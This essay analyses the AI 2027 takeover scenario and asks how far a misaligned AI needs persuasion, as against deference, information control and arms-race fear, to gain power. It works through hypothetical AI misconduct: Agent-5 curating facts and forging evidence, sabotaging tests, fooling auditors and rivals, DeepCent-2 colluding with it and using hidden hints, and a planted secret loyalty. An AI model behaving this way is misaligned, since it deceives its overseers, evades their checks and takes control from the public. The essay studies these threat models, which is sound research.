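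Governments already use AI assistants, though none is superhuman yet. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* collects several cases. It is an early 2026 post by someone who has run tabletop exercises designed by AI 2027's authors. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He planned to "make all appropriate data" from military IT systems available to AI. A senior American general said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". In Canada, a party leadership candidate campaigned against AI taking workers' jobs, but he or one of his staff used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions online.

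These cases show that officials are willing to use AI, but not how far they follow its advice on serious matters. A comment under the post gives a more worrying example from Britain. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because of evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The local police chief later left his post over the affair. The AI influenced a decision that affected thousands of people because somebody failed to check its work, not because it had a plan or made a clever argument.

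People can also become attached to an AI with ordinary abilities. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite more protests. By then, OpenAI said, only about 0.1% of users chose it each day.

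The first withdrawal of GPT-4o is good evidence for one part of the story. A fairly small group of attached users made the company reverse its decision, and nobody thinks GPT-4o was a superhuman persuader. The second withdrawal shows that users' attachment does not always save a model, at least when the company has a newer one to offer and most people have moved on. Agent-5 has fewer users in December 2027, but they include the people who would have to approve its removal, and they would also lose their best employee.

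Sam Altman has described how this kind of dependence could go wrong without any scheming. He imagines a future in which people can't understand what AIs are doing but have to rely on them, and society goes somewhere strange "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025). Agent-5 does scheme, but it gets its place in government in much the same way as the AIs Altman describes would.

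Even an adviser who gives good advice may need some persuasive skill. An essay from the Rotman School of Management recalls a *Star Trek* episode in which the android Data takes command of a ship. His decisions are sound, but he doesn't explain them, and his officers nearly mutiny. The essay argues that AI strategists will fail if they can't persuade people to trust them. Agent-5 therefore needs at least enough skill to explain its decisions and reassure nervous officials. A competent lobbyist can do this for clients, so an AI with the same skill would be persuasive enough.

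### Is this persuasion or deference?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI is trying to make him distrust his longtime adviser. The AI warns him about the adviser directly. His chief of staff, a think-tank report and many messages from voters all seem to agree, but they all rely on the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. He believes the AI because he remembers once ignoring its warning about an infrastructure bill, after which his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

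A example with invented numbers shows why the apparent agreement misleads him. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the charge against the adviser is true, then hears it from six sources, each twice as likely to make the charge if it is true than if it is false. If the sources are independent, his odds rise from 1:9 to 64:9, and he should be about 88% sure. If all six repeat one source, the odds rise only to 2:9, or about 18%. If the AI would have made the charge whether or not it was true, he should still be at 10%.

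The post predicts that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, and that those who check everything will move more slowly and lose to those who don't. It argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. It does not claim that an AI could convince people of absurdities such as 1+1=3.

One commenter doubted that this would be so dangerous with AIs only somewhat better than today's. Governments have always had biased technical advisers, who tend to exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, and democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI to cause similar problems unless decision-makers could no longer understand events even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other. Companies would probably also restrict what their AIs said about the largest questions, such as whether AIs are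 misaligned.

The post's author replied that human advisers rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that the politicians they advise still do most of the important thinking. A powerful AI would be more like a private secretary and a brilliant adviser combined, summarising documents and conversations that its users never saw in full. The author also conceded that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, because much of its influence would come from its record of success and its control over information.

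The commenter accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as Agent-4 or Agent-5, but thought it odd to call this persuasion. They preferred "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence".

In AI 2027, officials follow Agent-5 because doing so has worked. Their deference would lead to good policy if Agent-5 were honest, but they approve whatever its selection of facts leads to, so its control over information still matters. Whether we call this persuasion or deference also affects what people try to fix. Training officials to resist charm and pressure would do little when their adviser is usually right. They need an honest adviser, or some way to notice when their adviser is being dishonest.

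The commenter's trust in the companies does not help in the scenario, because OpenBrain can no longer tell when Agent-5 is lying. That trust is more reassuring for weaker AIs, whose developers may still be able to correct them.

### Would the skill of the best politicians be enough?

The AI has a harder political task in Kastner's spin-off, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025). OpenBrain's chief executive uses Agent-3 to plant a secret loyalty to himself in the company's next AIs. The government begins its oversight too late to find it. When members of the Oversight Committee consider seizing more power, Agent-4 deters them by exaggerating the risks. Rival companies insist on auditing Agent-5, but it fools them during testing, and officials dismiss the rivals' remaining complaints as envy.

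By late 2028, Agent-5 is advising every ambitious person who wants its advice. It gives the chief executive slightly better advice and quietly sabotages his opponents at important moments. It also runs or writes the software that selects what people see on most social media, where it promotes flattering stories about him. A friendly new President makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the people around the President with his own. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at 2% to 20%, assuming the AIs themselves do not take over.

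Kastner suggested that an AI with the skill of the best human politicians might be enough for this, assuming it was very well informed and could influence everyone in a coordinated way. He stressed that the chief executive already has power and prestige, so the executive might have risen some way without AI, given luck and political talent.

The reader who had at first mistaken Agent-5 for merely superhuman at politics doubted that an AI of that level could do so much by subtle means. This reader guessed that biased media and a little sabotage would multiply the odds of a dictatorship by ten at most. If the chance without such help were 1%, it would rise to only about 9% (from odds of 1:99 to 10:99). With Agent-5's much higher score, the reader thought success was more likely than not. The amount of political skill mattered to this sceptic because the chief executive's rise is so unlikely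 to begin with.

Agent-5 needs much less from officials in the race ending. They only have to keep using an assistant they like, and the chance that they would was never anywhere near as low as 1%. Kastner's suggestion fits their case better than his own. A very talented politician who also knew every senior official's private plans would be formidable, and officials tell Agent-5 their plans because they want its help. An AI with only a lobbyist's skill would hear most of the same secrets but would probably use them less well. It might ask one official for a favour that another had already warned him about. Such mistakes would matter little while the AI only has to remain useful, but they could be a serious handicap when it needs dozens of officials to approve something new at once.

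## Why do two militaries and two governments hand over control?

Each military hands control to its AI because it fears that the other side's AI weapons will leave it defenceless. A year later, both governments accept a treaty that is supposed to end the danger. Neither step depends much on the AIs' charm, but the AIs shape what people know at both steps, and the treaty also depends on the AIs secretly cooperating with each other.

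### The warning to the generals

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, including drones, robots and advanced hypersonic missiles, and warns of an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to provide weapons within a few months that can resist all this. The commanders put aside their unease about letting machines act without a person's approval, and speed up Agent-5's entry into the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

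AI 2027 leaves open whether the Chinese weapons exist when Agent-5 first describes them, but this soon stops mattering because the warnings lead both countries to build more weapons. Suppose each country has 1,000 combat drones in January, and each country's AI warns that the other will have 5,000 by June. Both countries respond by building 4,000 more, and in June each sees 5,000 drones on the other side. Both forecasts have come true, though perhaps neither would have without the warnings. Both AIs now have a better record, and a general who doubted the warning in January looks foolish.

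Countries already react to each other like this without any scheming AI. After a Chinese display of self-flying drones, American officials pushed domestic companies to catch up, and Anduril started making similar drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule, according to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that America has fallen far behind China in drones and robots, and that its weapons often cost vastly more than the systems they have to fight. Agent-5 could quote this argument even if it had no talent for making its own.

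To accept Agent-5's proposal, a commander has to believe that China's new weapons could defeat America's existing forces, and that Agent-5 can build a counter to them in time, but not if it has to wait for human approval. These beliefs are fairly easy to hold when China is a few months behind and Agent-5 has beaten every human strategist in wargames. The commander also has to trust Agent-5, but the evidence for its loyalty is much weaker, consisting largely of a forged tool and some months without trouble. Still, he only has to think that betrayal by Agent-5 is less likely than defeat by China.

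The nuclear part of the warning may be the most effective. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Agent-5's warning undermines that confidence. According to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the weapons Agent-5 might offer in return include a fleet of a few thousand undersea drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines and can attack them all at once. If America built that fleet, the Chinese AIs could truthfully tell Beijing that its ability to retaliate was in danger.

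The same note suggests using Agent-5 for military intelligence, where it could study the data that close to a million people now process and draw better conclusions faster. Agent-5, which recommends more military AI, would then also interpret the evidence for needing it. A general who wanted a second opinion on that evidence would probably get it from another copy of Agent-5.

### The missile gap

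In the late 1950s, many Americans exaggerated a foreign threat without AI persuasion. They believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In 1959 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that they were mass-producing the missiles. He was bluffing, but Soviet secrecy made it hard for American intelligence to find out.

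Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study of the episode published by the CIA, describes how self-interest shaped estimates where evidence was lacking. In an official 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, predicted much higher Soviet missile numbers than the Army and Navy did.

| Who made the estimate | Soviet missiles by mid-1960 | Soviet missiles by mid-1961 |
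|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 35 | About 200 |
| CIA | Between the other two | Between the other two |
| Army and Navy | A few | About 50 |

All of these estimates were too high. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, America was ahead. By then it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the scare helped establish nuclear arms race patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War.

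A boastful rival and an audience with reasons to believe him were enough to start the missile gap scare, so Agent-5 would hardly need superhuman persuasion to start a similar one. Bad intelligence was only part of the cause. A 1968 draft in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says the official estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". The CIA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Sputnik alone would have frightened many people.

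Independent evidence eventually ended the scare. In August 1960, the first fully successful mission of the Corona spy satellites brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev had only a few working missiles. To be sure that there were no others, analysts had to photograph every place where missiles might be. The September 1961 estimate came close to the truth, four years after the first Soviet test.

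Commanders in 2028 would find it harder to correct a false warning than commanders did in 1960. An intercontinental missile of the 1950s needed a huge launch site, but an AI's plan for a nuclear strike could be stored on any computer, and satellites couldn't show that no such plan existed. In 1960, rivalry between the armed services produced competing estimates. If every service relies on Agent-5, they may all get the same estimate. Commanders would also have much less time, because the robot economy is growing so fast.

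The comparison explains the arms buildup better than it explains the loss of human control. The Air Force already wanted more missiles, and the inflated threat gave it a justification. The commanders in AI 2027, by contrast, have to give up some of their own authority, which armed forces usually dislike doing. AI 2027's summary says the humans wanted wider deployment anyway, but that is more obviously true of the new weapons than of removing people from decisions.

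### Would officers trust the AI?

The best direct evidence gives some reason to doubt that officers would trust an AI too easily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong, and had the chance to change their answer. The cadets changed it 14% of the time and the civilians 23%.

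Some of this difference may reflect skill. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right and the civilians 52%, and people who are better at a task have less reason to take advice. The cadets also did the experiment three years after the civilians, in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Still, they were more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people. This fits the earlier finding that national security professionals gave algorithms less weight than ordinary people did.

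Both groups changed their answers most often when the adviser was an AI that had supposedly been tested extensively. That is less reassuring, because Agent-5 can produce excellent test results whether or not it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people make more errors from over-relying on an automated system when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People whose adviser has been right for months get little practice at catching its errors.

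Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected the combat system's identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Agent-5 could fairly cite that case to a hesitant officer.

By 2026, the American military was already using AI to speed up attacks. Maven Smart System, a program that helps find and identify targets, had earlier let a unit of 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. People still made the decisions, but a commander with thousands of targets can't examine each one for long. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop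 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that relying too heavily on AI in this way is a greater danger than autonomous weapons. If so, the commanders in AI 2027 may lose much of their control before anyone formally removes them from the loop.

In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing whether the company could keep its AI out of uses such as autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll from that month in which only 21% of American adults favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured researching them without deploying them. In the scenario, OpenBrain puts up no resistance like Anthropic's, which makes Agent-5's job easier.

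The military deployment therefore passes the substitution test, though less clearly than the Committee's decisions do. An AI with a lobbyist's skill could frighten the generals, especially if it also controlled the intelligence they saw. But it might take longer to overcome their wish to stay in charge, and a year's delay would matter a great deal in this scenario.

### How the 2029 treaty works

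In AI 2027, both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt the insects, and missiles that are harder to intercept by 2029. The rest of the world watches in horror. The two AIs then propose to end the arms race by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, whose goal is for both countries to flourish. Both countries would replace their existing AIs with it.

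Each side of an arms treaty fears that the other will cheat, and the proposal solves this problem. Under international monitoring, the two countries gradually swap their old chips for new ones that run Consensus-1. If America cheated after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of China's. It could hide a few datacentres, but once most of its chips ran Consensus-1, its own AI would find them. A treaty that doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions would appeal to governments that had found older methods inadequate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

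The weakness is that the inspectors check whether each country has installed Consensus-1, but not its goals. In the story, Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, which prefer sharing the world to fighting over it.

Each government has a sensible reason to think that it is safe. America doesn't need to trust DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, because Agent-5 can inspect the design, and China can likewise rely on DeepCent-2 to catch any American trick. One loyal AI would be enough to expose the plan. Suppose an official thinks that each AI has a 20% chance of being disloyal. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is

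0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

But DeepCent learned a lot from the stolen Agent-2, and both companies were in a hurry, so they may well have made the same mistakes. If one AI's disloyalty made the other's 80% likely, the chance would be

0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16%.

Two disloyal AIs would still have to make a deal and keep it secret, and it is uncertain whether real rivals would. In AI 2027, DeepCent-2 recognises in early 2028 that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself, and they agree to support each other against the humans. This happens before the military buildup, so the matching warnings in Washington and Beijing may have been part of the deal. The buildup could also have happened without a deal, since two AIs that each wanted more power would have had reason to give the same warning. But the treaty depended on the deal, because a loyal DeepCent-2 would have told Beijing what Consensus-1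 was for.

The handover requires very little persuasion by comparison. Both countries are frightened and want the buildup to stop, and a competent human diplomat could recommend a treaty that seems to give them peace without requiring them to trust each other.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues later proposed a very different agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the plan, America and China make a verified deal to ban runaway AI progress and spend about a decade on alignment. People would make that deal before they had superintelligent advisers, so they would not have to ask a possibly disloyal AI whether its own successor was safe.

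### A true warning that fails

In the slowdown ending, a true warning fails to persuade the Chinese government. China's leaders are not naive about AI at first. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick solution, and the leaders wishfully pick one that seems to work. By June 2028, DeepCent-2 is working inside the military, and its record as an adviser has helped win the leaders' trust.

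At a summit that month, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights. The Chinese reasonably suspect a trick and refuse, because the weights are among their most valuable secrets and America has been sabotaging their AI project for months.

The Americans then propose tests that the Chinese could run in their own datacentres. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of security at those datacentres, but the conversation makes no progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider whether American officials could back up their claim by taking an AI lie detector test, but China would not trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could have tampered with a Chinese one.

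DeepCent-2 soon confirms the warning by secretly offering to betray China. It makes the offer easy to deny, perhaps by using hints in its public writing that only Safer-4 can interpret. The two AIs agree on a treaty much like the one in the race ending, with a public version that hides the real terms. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only the public version, while Safer-4 reports everything to the White House. The Americans therefore go along with a deception that would have fooled them too in the race ending.

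The failed warning doesn't fit the view that a superintelligence could talk people into anything. AI 2027 describes Safer-4 as much better at politics than Bismarck, the nineteenth-century German statesman, and some of the American delegates are listening to its advice through earpieces. The warning is true, but even with Safer-4's help they can't overcome China's distrust. The Chinese have a superhuman persuader on their laptops too, DeepCent-2, which could cancel out Safer-4's influence. But they would have had good reason to reject the American offer even if DeepCent-2 had said nothing.

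Real Chinese leaders might be more receptive to an earlier warning. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a research institute that worries about AI takeover, quotes President Xi Jinping's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Before talks between the two governments in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to share their concerns about losing control of AI. Public statements are easy to make, and Xi's don't show that he would accept an American claim about a particular Chinese model. But in 2026 his own engineers could still have tested such a claim without relying on a superhuman AI to guard the datacentre.

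## Why does the public stop objecting?

Most Americans in AI 2027 stop objecting after AI has brought them money and new medicines. By then, company leaders and officials have overruled them on the decisions that mattered most, so the AIs don't need to persuade the public of anything during 2027.

### Overruling the public in 2027

The public is hostile from the start. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the company's net approval that month at −35%, with 25% of Americans approving, 60% disapproving and 15% unsure. Many people like the product more than the company, and 10% of Americans now consider an AI a close friend.

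By August, net approval is falling towards −40%, although the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance and points to a booming stock market. After the leak in October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger.

In the race ending, none of this stops OpenBrain. The Committee votes to keep using Agent-4 during the backlash, and the President turns down China's offer in November although most Americans favour talks. The next national election is a year away. Public pressure helps decide the vote in the slowdown ending, but in the race ending officials fear China more than they fear voters.

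Something similar happened in 2026. In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When asked to choose, 73% put safe development above staying ahead of other countries. President Trump continued to back fast development.

Officials can also find support for racing China in public opinion. In a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought America had to develop AI faster than China. A President who wants to race can act on the opinion about China and ignore the public's wish for a slowdown.

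The race ending doesn't mention the November 2028 presidential election, when voters could have punished the people who overruled them. In the slowdown ending, every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe, so a voter who wants AI stopped has nobody to vote for. Real voters may have the same trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either major party had an advantage on the issue.

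### The story's figures and real polls

Polls in 2026 found almost as much hostility to AI as the scenario describes in 2027, though the poll questions were about AI in general rather than one company. The table uses the Reuters poll, Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

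| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of OpenBrain, July 2027 (AI 2027) | 25% | 60% | −35 |
| AI's effect on society (Reuters and Ipsos) | 11% | 39% | −28 |
| AI's effect on society (Pew Research Center) | 16% | 40% | −24 |
| AI's effect on society (ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos) | 42% | 57% | −15 |

The results of the real polls probably vary more because of the answer choices they offered than because of differences in opinion. Nearly everyone in the ABC poll took a side, while half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or didn't answer.

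People were more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally. Pew found that 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. People evidently use a technology they think is bad for society, so Agent-5 could transform the economy without its customers approving of it. But these figures give little reason to think that using AI makes people like it.

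Opinion about AI can change quickly, though it usually doesn't. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The figure then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. A survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened. The share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

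AI 2027 needs a larger change than either of these, in the opposite direction and in about a year. But people can stop objecting without becoming supporters. Starting from OpenBrain's figures for July 2027, net approval would rise to zero if 17.5% of Americans switched from disapproving to approving. It would also rise to zero if 35% went from disapproving to unsure, leaving 25% approving, 25% disapproving and 50% unsure. The AIs would be just as free to carry on in the second case.

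### Paying people who lose their jobs

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the people who lose their jobs to it are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue is growing very fast, politicians are unusually generous to the unemployed, and new medicines arrive every week. By 2029 people without real work collect a luxurious basic income. Most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose extraordinary entertainment over complaining online.

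In AI 2027, the amount of financial support seems to affect whether the public objects. Job training and unemployment insurance don't stop OpenBrain's approval from falling in August 2027. That autumn, in the slowdown ending, Congress sends displaced workers payments like those it sent during the COVID pandemic, but the public still turns further against AI. People stop objecting only when the support is lavish and the whole economy is booming.

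There is some evidence that compensation reduces political anger over lost jobs. The political scientist Yotam Margalit studied American job losses caused by foreign competition. Between the elections of 2000 and 2004, these losses reduced the vote for the sitting president, but by less in places where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. That doesn't show that the workers were happy. They could also hope to find another job, which fewer people could do in the scenario's 2028.

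The least believable part of the story's account of the public is probably that people are "happy to be replaced." TechSpot (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to protect workers. A basic income would replace a person's wages, but not the colleagues or the standing that came with the job.

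The plot would still work if the public were resigned rather than happy. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He objects to what is happening, but it could continue without anyone persuading him of anything.

The AIs need active help from some ordinary people in 2028, because displaced workers build the factories in the special economic zones. They take the jobs for very high pay and a share in the companies. An unemployed electrician could take such a job while believing that Agent-5 was dangerous, especially if he expected somebody else to take it otherwise.

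### Did the public model change people's minds?

The slowdown ending gives more detail about public opinion and includes the clearest case of mass persuasion in AI 2027. In May 2028, OpenBrain releases a smaller but still superhuman version of Safer-4, with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. Nobody tells the public about these instructions. Humans order this campaign, and the AI carrying it out has the goals its developers intended.

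| When | What people get | What they hear | How they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Payments for displaced workers | The President and OpenBrain's chief executive take safety very seriously | The mood turns more anti-AI |
| March 2028 | Promises of a safety net | The Vice President says the administration prevented dangerous superintelligence | OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%, and the Vice President trails badly |
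| May 2028 | Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job | The public AI begins promoting AI | AI 2027 gives no figures |
| July 2028 | A peace treaty with China | News of the treaty | People feel optimistic, and the Vice President's polls shoot up |
| September 2028 | A slower arms buildup | The government releases more information | The Vice President leads by five points |

OpenBrain's approval has already recovered from nearly −40% to about −20% when the new model comes out. The Vice President's poll numbers jump after the treaty, two months after the release. AI 2027 attributes his recovery to the treaty, the slower arms buildup and the government's greater openness, and doesn't mention the instructions again. Better speeches can't easily explain his lead either, because both candidates have similar access to AI help.

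The secret campaign could still have contributed. It runs all summer, overlapping with the treaty and the promises of a basic income, and a trusted AI could easily make a treaty look better than it was. In the real experiments described earlier, talking to an AI moved support for American presidential candidates by only 2 to 3 points. That could decide a close election, but probably not one in which the candidate was trailing badly. A superhuman AI that people consulted every day might have a larger effect.

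Comparing the two endings helps a little. In the race ending, people are content by the middle of 2028, while both countries are still arming and a year before their treaty. So AI 2027 seems to assume that money, cures and good management can be enough without peace. But Agent-5 would have its own reasons to promote itself, even without instructions. And because the same people wrote both endings, the agreement between them is evidence only of what those writers find plausible.

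### The sceptics who mellow

In 2028, Agent-5 wins over many of the remaining sceptics through long conversations. By then, the sceptics have already lost most of their audience.

In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues sketch how an argument between a sceptic and another human would go. The sceptic says that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases (structured arguments that an AI is safe), that these aren't proofs, and that he has found subtle flaws in their assumptions. He is right, but he loses the argument when the other person replies that nothing bad has happened so far and that the subject has become tiresome.

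Some of the reassurance the public receives is also true. Before the public release, a safety case shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests, and AI 2027 confirms in another note that this is correct. But the safety case covers misuse by people such as terrorists, and the sceptics are worried about Agent-5's own goals. Someone who heard that the AI had passed a rigorous safety review could easily miss the difference.

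In AI 2027, the sceptics become a joke mainly because they predicted disasters that didn't happen. In the real 2026, AI companies had several public failures, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September in the Reuters poll, although a change that small could be chance. A similar incident in 2028 would probably restore the sceptics' reputation, however lovable Agent-5 was. Agent-5 prevents this through patience rather than charm, by behaving well in public.

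Charm could matter with a sceptic who still had power. For example, a few long conversations with an AI might dissuade a senator with a committee and a good investigator from holding hearings. AI 2027 doesn't describe anyone like this among the people who mellow.

The AIs also capture the media by 2030, when Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that its pollution would have provoked resistance earlier, and they attribute the permission to the trillions of dollars at stake and the "total capture of government and media". They don't explain how the AIs captured the media. It could have happened through ownership, propaganda or dependence on software designed by Agent-5, which people in the media have used since December 2027. The capture reduces resistance in the last months, but by then the robots could have taken the land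 without permission.

### Losing influence without a persuasive AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI were scheming against them. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. The economy needs workers, who receive about 60% of America's national income, and companies need customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

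If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to rely on people less. Those that refuse lose to competitors that use AI. This can happen even if nobody wants the final result and each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $85 billion of it from workers. If a tenth of the workers strike for a year, the government loses $8.5 billion. If AI companies later pay $90 billion and workers $10 billion, the same strike costs it $1 billion. The government then has much less reason to listen to the strikers, even if they are just as numerous and angry.

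A basic income doesn't restore people's influence, because it makes them dependent on the government for their living when the government no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and apparent prosperity could hide this loss of power for some time.

The public's loss of economic leverage explains the later years of AI 2027 better than persuasion does. Even in the slowdown ending, people start to realize in 2029 that within a few years almost all government revenue will come from AI companies. AI 2027 compares this to a poor country with oil fields. The AI in that ending is on the side of its human masters, but most people still have little say. Making AIs more honest or teaching people to resist manipulation would not solve that problem.

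*Gradual Disempowerment* is less useful for explaining 2027. When the Committee votes, the government still depends on ordinary taxes and human soldiers, and companies still need workers. The public loses the argument anyway, because a few people can make the decision in secret and are frightened of China. The theory also doesn't rely on forged evidence or a secret deal between two AIs, so it can't account for how much those things speed up the takeover. It also describes a different path to extinction, in which people might gradually become unable to afford land, energy and food, whereas Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone at once.

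In Kulveit and colleagues' theory, persuasion speeds up a change that economic competition would cause anyway. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, and AI companions and propaganda to shape what people believe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises theories of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A hostile public might interrupt that improvement. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new datacentres in the country, and datacentres had become an important issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Voters could slow AI down by blocking enough datacentres while companies and governments still needed their work and taxes. They would have many chances if their influence faded over decades, but in AI 2027 they have only about a year.

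## Could sceptics, rival AIs or personal AI advisers have stopped it?

An honest AI nearly as capable as Agent-5 might have stopped the takeover, but nobody in the race ending has one. The human sceptics can't prove what they suspect, and the only AI that understands what Agent-5 is doing gains more by making a deal with it.

### How the opposition fails

Agent-5's critics have only circumstantial evidence, and earlier false alarms have cost them most of their audience.

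The critics lack access to the AI. In the slowdown ending, researchers get their proof by questioning isolated copies of Agent-4. A senator or journalist can't do this because OpenBrain controls the copies. A few days of access to the model would probably help the critics more than better arguments would.

OpenBrain's American rivals start the story three to nine months behind. They have plenty of hardware. In a note on early 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues give them a combined total of about five times DeepCent's computing power. But once AIs do the research, being a few months behind means having a much weaker model. The race ending doesn't describe what happens to these companies.

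The remaining candidate is DeepCent-2, which recognises Agent-5's deception but makes its secret deal with Agent-5 instead of warning Beijing. A rival AI that can detect a plot therefore protects people only if it would also rather expose the plot than join it.

### Why a second adviser matters

Having no competitor may help Agent-5 more than being eloquent does. In the experiments described earlier, an AI moved opinions by about 13 points and ordinary people moved them by about 5, in each case with nobody arguing back. Suppose opposing arguments cancel out. If one AI pushes a minister 13 points towards yes and a slightly weaker AI pushes her 11 points towards no, she moves only 2 points towards yes, less than the 5 points an ordinary speaker with no opponent would move her.

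Real arguments don't cancel out so exactly, but a second adviser could also tell the minister things the first had left out. The second adviser would have to be independent, not another copy of Agent-5.

### Would people act against their own interests?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in persuasion tests usually have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.

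The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers don't refute this prediction, because the participants risked at most a £1 bonus. Getting people to hand over a bank account or control of a country would be a much harder test of persuasion.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the limit they describe might not protect the officials in AI 2027. Those officials think they are serving their own interests, because the evidence that would change their minds is missing or forged, so they could give up control without knowing it.

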